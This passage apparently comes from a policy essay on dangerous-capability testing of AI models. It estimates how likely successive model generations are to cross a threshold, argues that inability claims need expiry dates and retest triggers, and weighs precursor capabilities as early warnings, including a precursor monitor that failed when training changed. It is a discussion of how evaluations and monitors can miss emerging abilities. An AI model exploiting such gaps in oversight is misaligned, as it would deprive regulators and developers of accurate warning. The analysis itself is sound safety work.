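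The time between generations also isn't fixed. Four generations take a year if a new one arrives every three months, and three years if one arrives every nine months.

### When generations are not independent

The formula assumes that every generation has the same chance, q, of crossing the threshold. One reason to doubt this is that models may get a little closer to the threshold each time, which should raise the chance of crossing. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points per generation, the chance that no model has crossed after four generations is only about 46%.

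We may also be unsure what q is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, for an average of 10%. The chance that no model has crossed is then 67% after four generations and 51% after eight, where the table gives 42%. The chance is higher because each generation that fails to cross makes the lower rate more likely. After four such generations, the chance that the next one crosses has dropped from 10% to about 7%. When q is uncertain, then, a run of failures is some evidence about the future, provided that the tests would have detected a success.

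Successive models also share training data, methods and weaknesses. One obstacle, such as a lack of written information about some laboratory skill, may hold all of them back. In an extreme case, there might be a 10% chance that the next generation overcomes it and, if it doesn't, no chance that later ones do. The figure would then stay at 87% however many generations followed. The same dependence can also increase the risk if one new training method removes the obstacle for every company at once.

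These changes move the answer after four generations from 64% to between 45% and 87%, so the 64% is not a reliable forecast. But under any of these assumptions, confidence in today's models is higher than confidence in all the models of the next few years.

### An expiry date

A claim that AI cannot do something needs a date, just as a certificate that a car is roadworthy usually expires after a year or so. The car may still be fine the day after, but the old inspection is no longer enough evidence that it is.

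The formula can help set one. Suppose a government wants to be at least 90% confident that no model can do the task. If it starts at 97%, its confidence stays above 90% for three more generations when q is 2% and for one when q is 5%. When q is 10%, its confidence falls below 90% as soon as the next generation arrives.

Companies already do something like this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to a new risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that companies can't run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer between the capability level at which they act and the level they consider dangerous. They measure the buffer in months or in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

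Waiting for a scheduled retest is too slow if something changes the week after a test. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. When the company decides that a risk is acceptable, it records its reasons, and also foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. Those conditions could be used to trigger retesting.

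To state an inability claim in full, testers might say that a particular model, tested in October 2026 with stated tools and effort, could not help a novice complete a particular task. They would also commit to repeating the test by April 2027, or sooner if a successor appears, a new scaffold raises scores on related tasks by ten points, or somebody reports a success. Unlike with a general claim that "AI can't do that", people could tell when to stop relying on this one.

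Anthropic says in the July version of its policy that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is changing too fast. That is honest, but leaving the evaluations unspecified makes it easier for a company to dismiss the results after seeing them.

### Waiting for a lesser ability to appear

The most attractive trigger would be a precursor capability, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as a smaller component that a model must have before it can gain a dangerous ability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous ability into a series of "early warning shots". Companies would report each one to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests found it, rather than waiting until release.

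Barnett and Thiergart object that testing for precursors to a dangerous ability works only if precursors exist, testers can measure them, and they appear early enough. A model might gain the dangerous ability before the next scheduled test. It might also gain the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, for example because a new training method improves both.

How often to test depends on how long before the dangerous ability the precursor appears, and on how long people take to respond. Suppose the precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability, and a company needs two months to put safeguards in place. Testing every two months would always give enough warning, but testing every six months would do so only a third of the time. If the gap were shorter than two months, even daily tests would not give enough warning.

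Developers have had some warning of dangerous capabilities, but sometimes only a month or two. Opus 4.6 could find browser flaws but not reliably exploit them, and Mythos Preview, which could do both, followed two months later. OpenAI says it announced stronger precautions in June 2025 as its models approached its High threshold in biology, and it began treating a model as High the next month.

Howe provides some evidence that a precursor can occur beyond one set of small models. In public models from three families, the attention pattern that precedes induction also appeared before the ability did. In one family, OLMo-2, the pattern had formed after 1 billion tokens of training, but the ability had not. The next saved copy Howe reports, at 21 billion tokens, had both. The ability could have emerged at any point in between, so infrequent testing can leave it unclear how much warning a precursor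 gives.

Howe got less encouraging results in another experiment, which used small networks that showed grokking. Howe built a monitor that kept false alarms rare and gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, but it gave no useful warning when Howe changed how the networks trained. A simpler signal still worked but was more prone to false alarms. Frontier developers constantly change their training methods, so a monitor fitted to one generation of models may fail on the next.

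False alarms matter much less if the precursor only triggers a new round of tests than if it halts a release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a large buffer between abilities that a developer must report and those that should make it pause work. A precursor that is wrong half the time could still be useful at the reporting stage.

The absence of a precursor is weaker evidence, because testers may have missed it or chosen the wrong one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how tests may underestimate an ability or detect a crossed threshold late. In one scenario, new models look safe, but testing has been limited and people are starting to report minor concerns. The paper advises a cautious government to assume the risk is higher than it looks and to test for abilities beyond those already causing concern.

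Testers also can't watch for precursors of an ability that nobody has imagined, because nobody knows what would come before it. To find such an ability, they have to rely on testing on fixed dates, searching broadly and reading reports from users.
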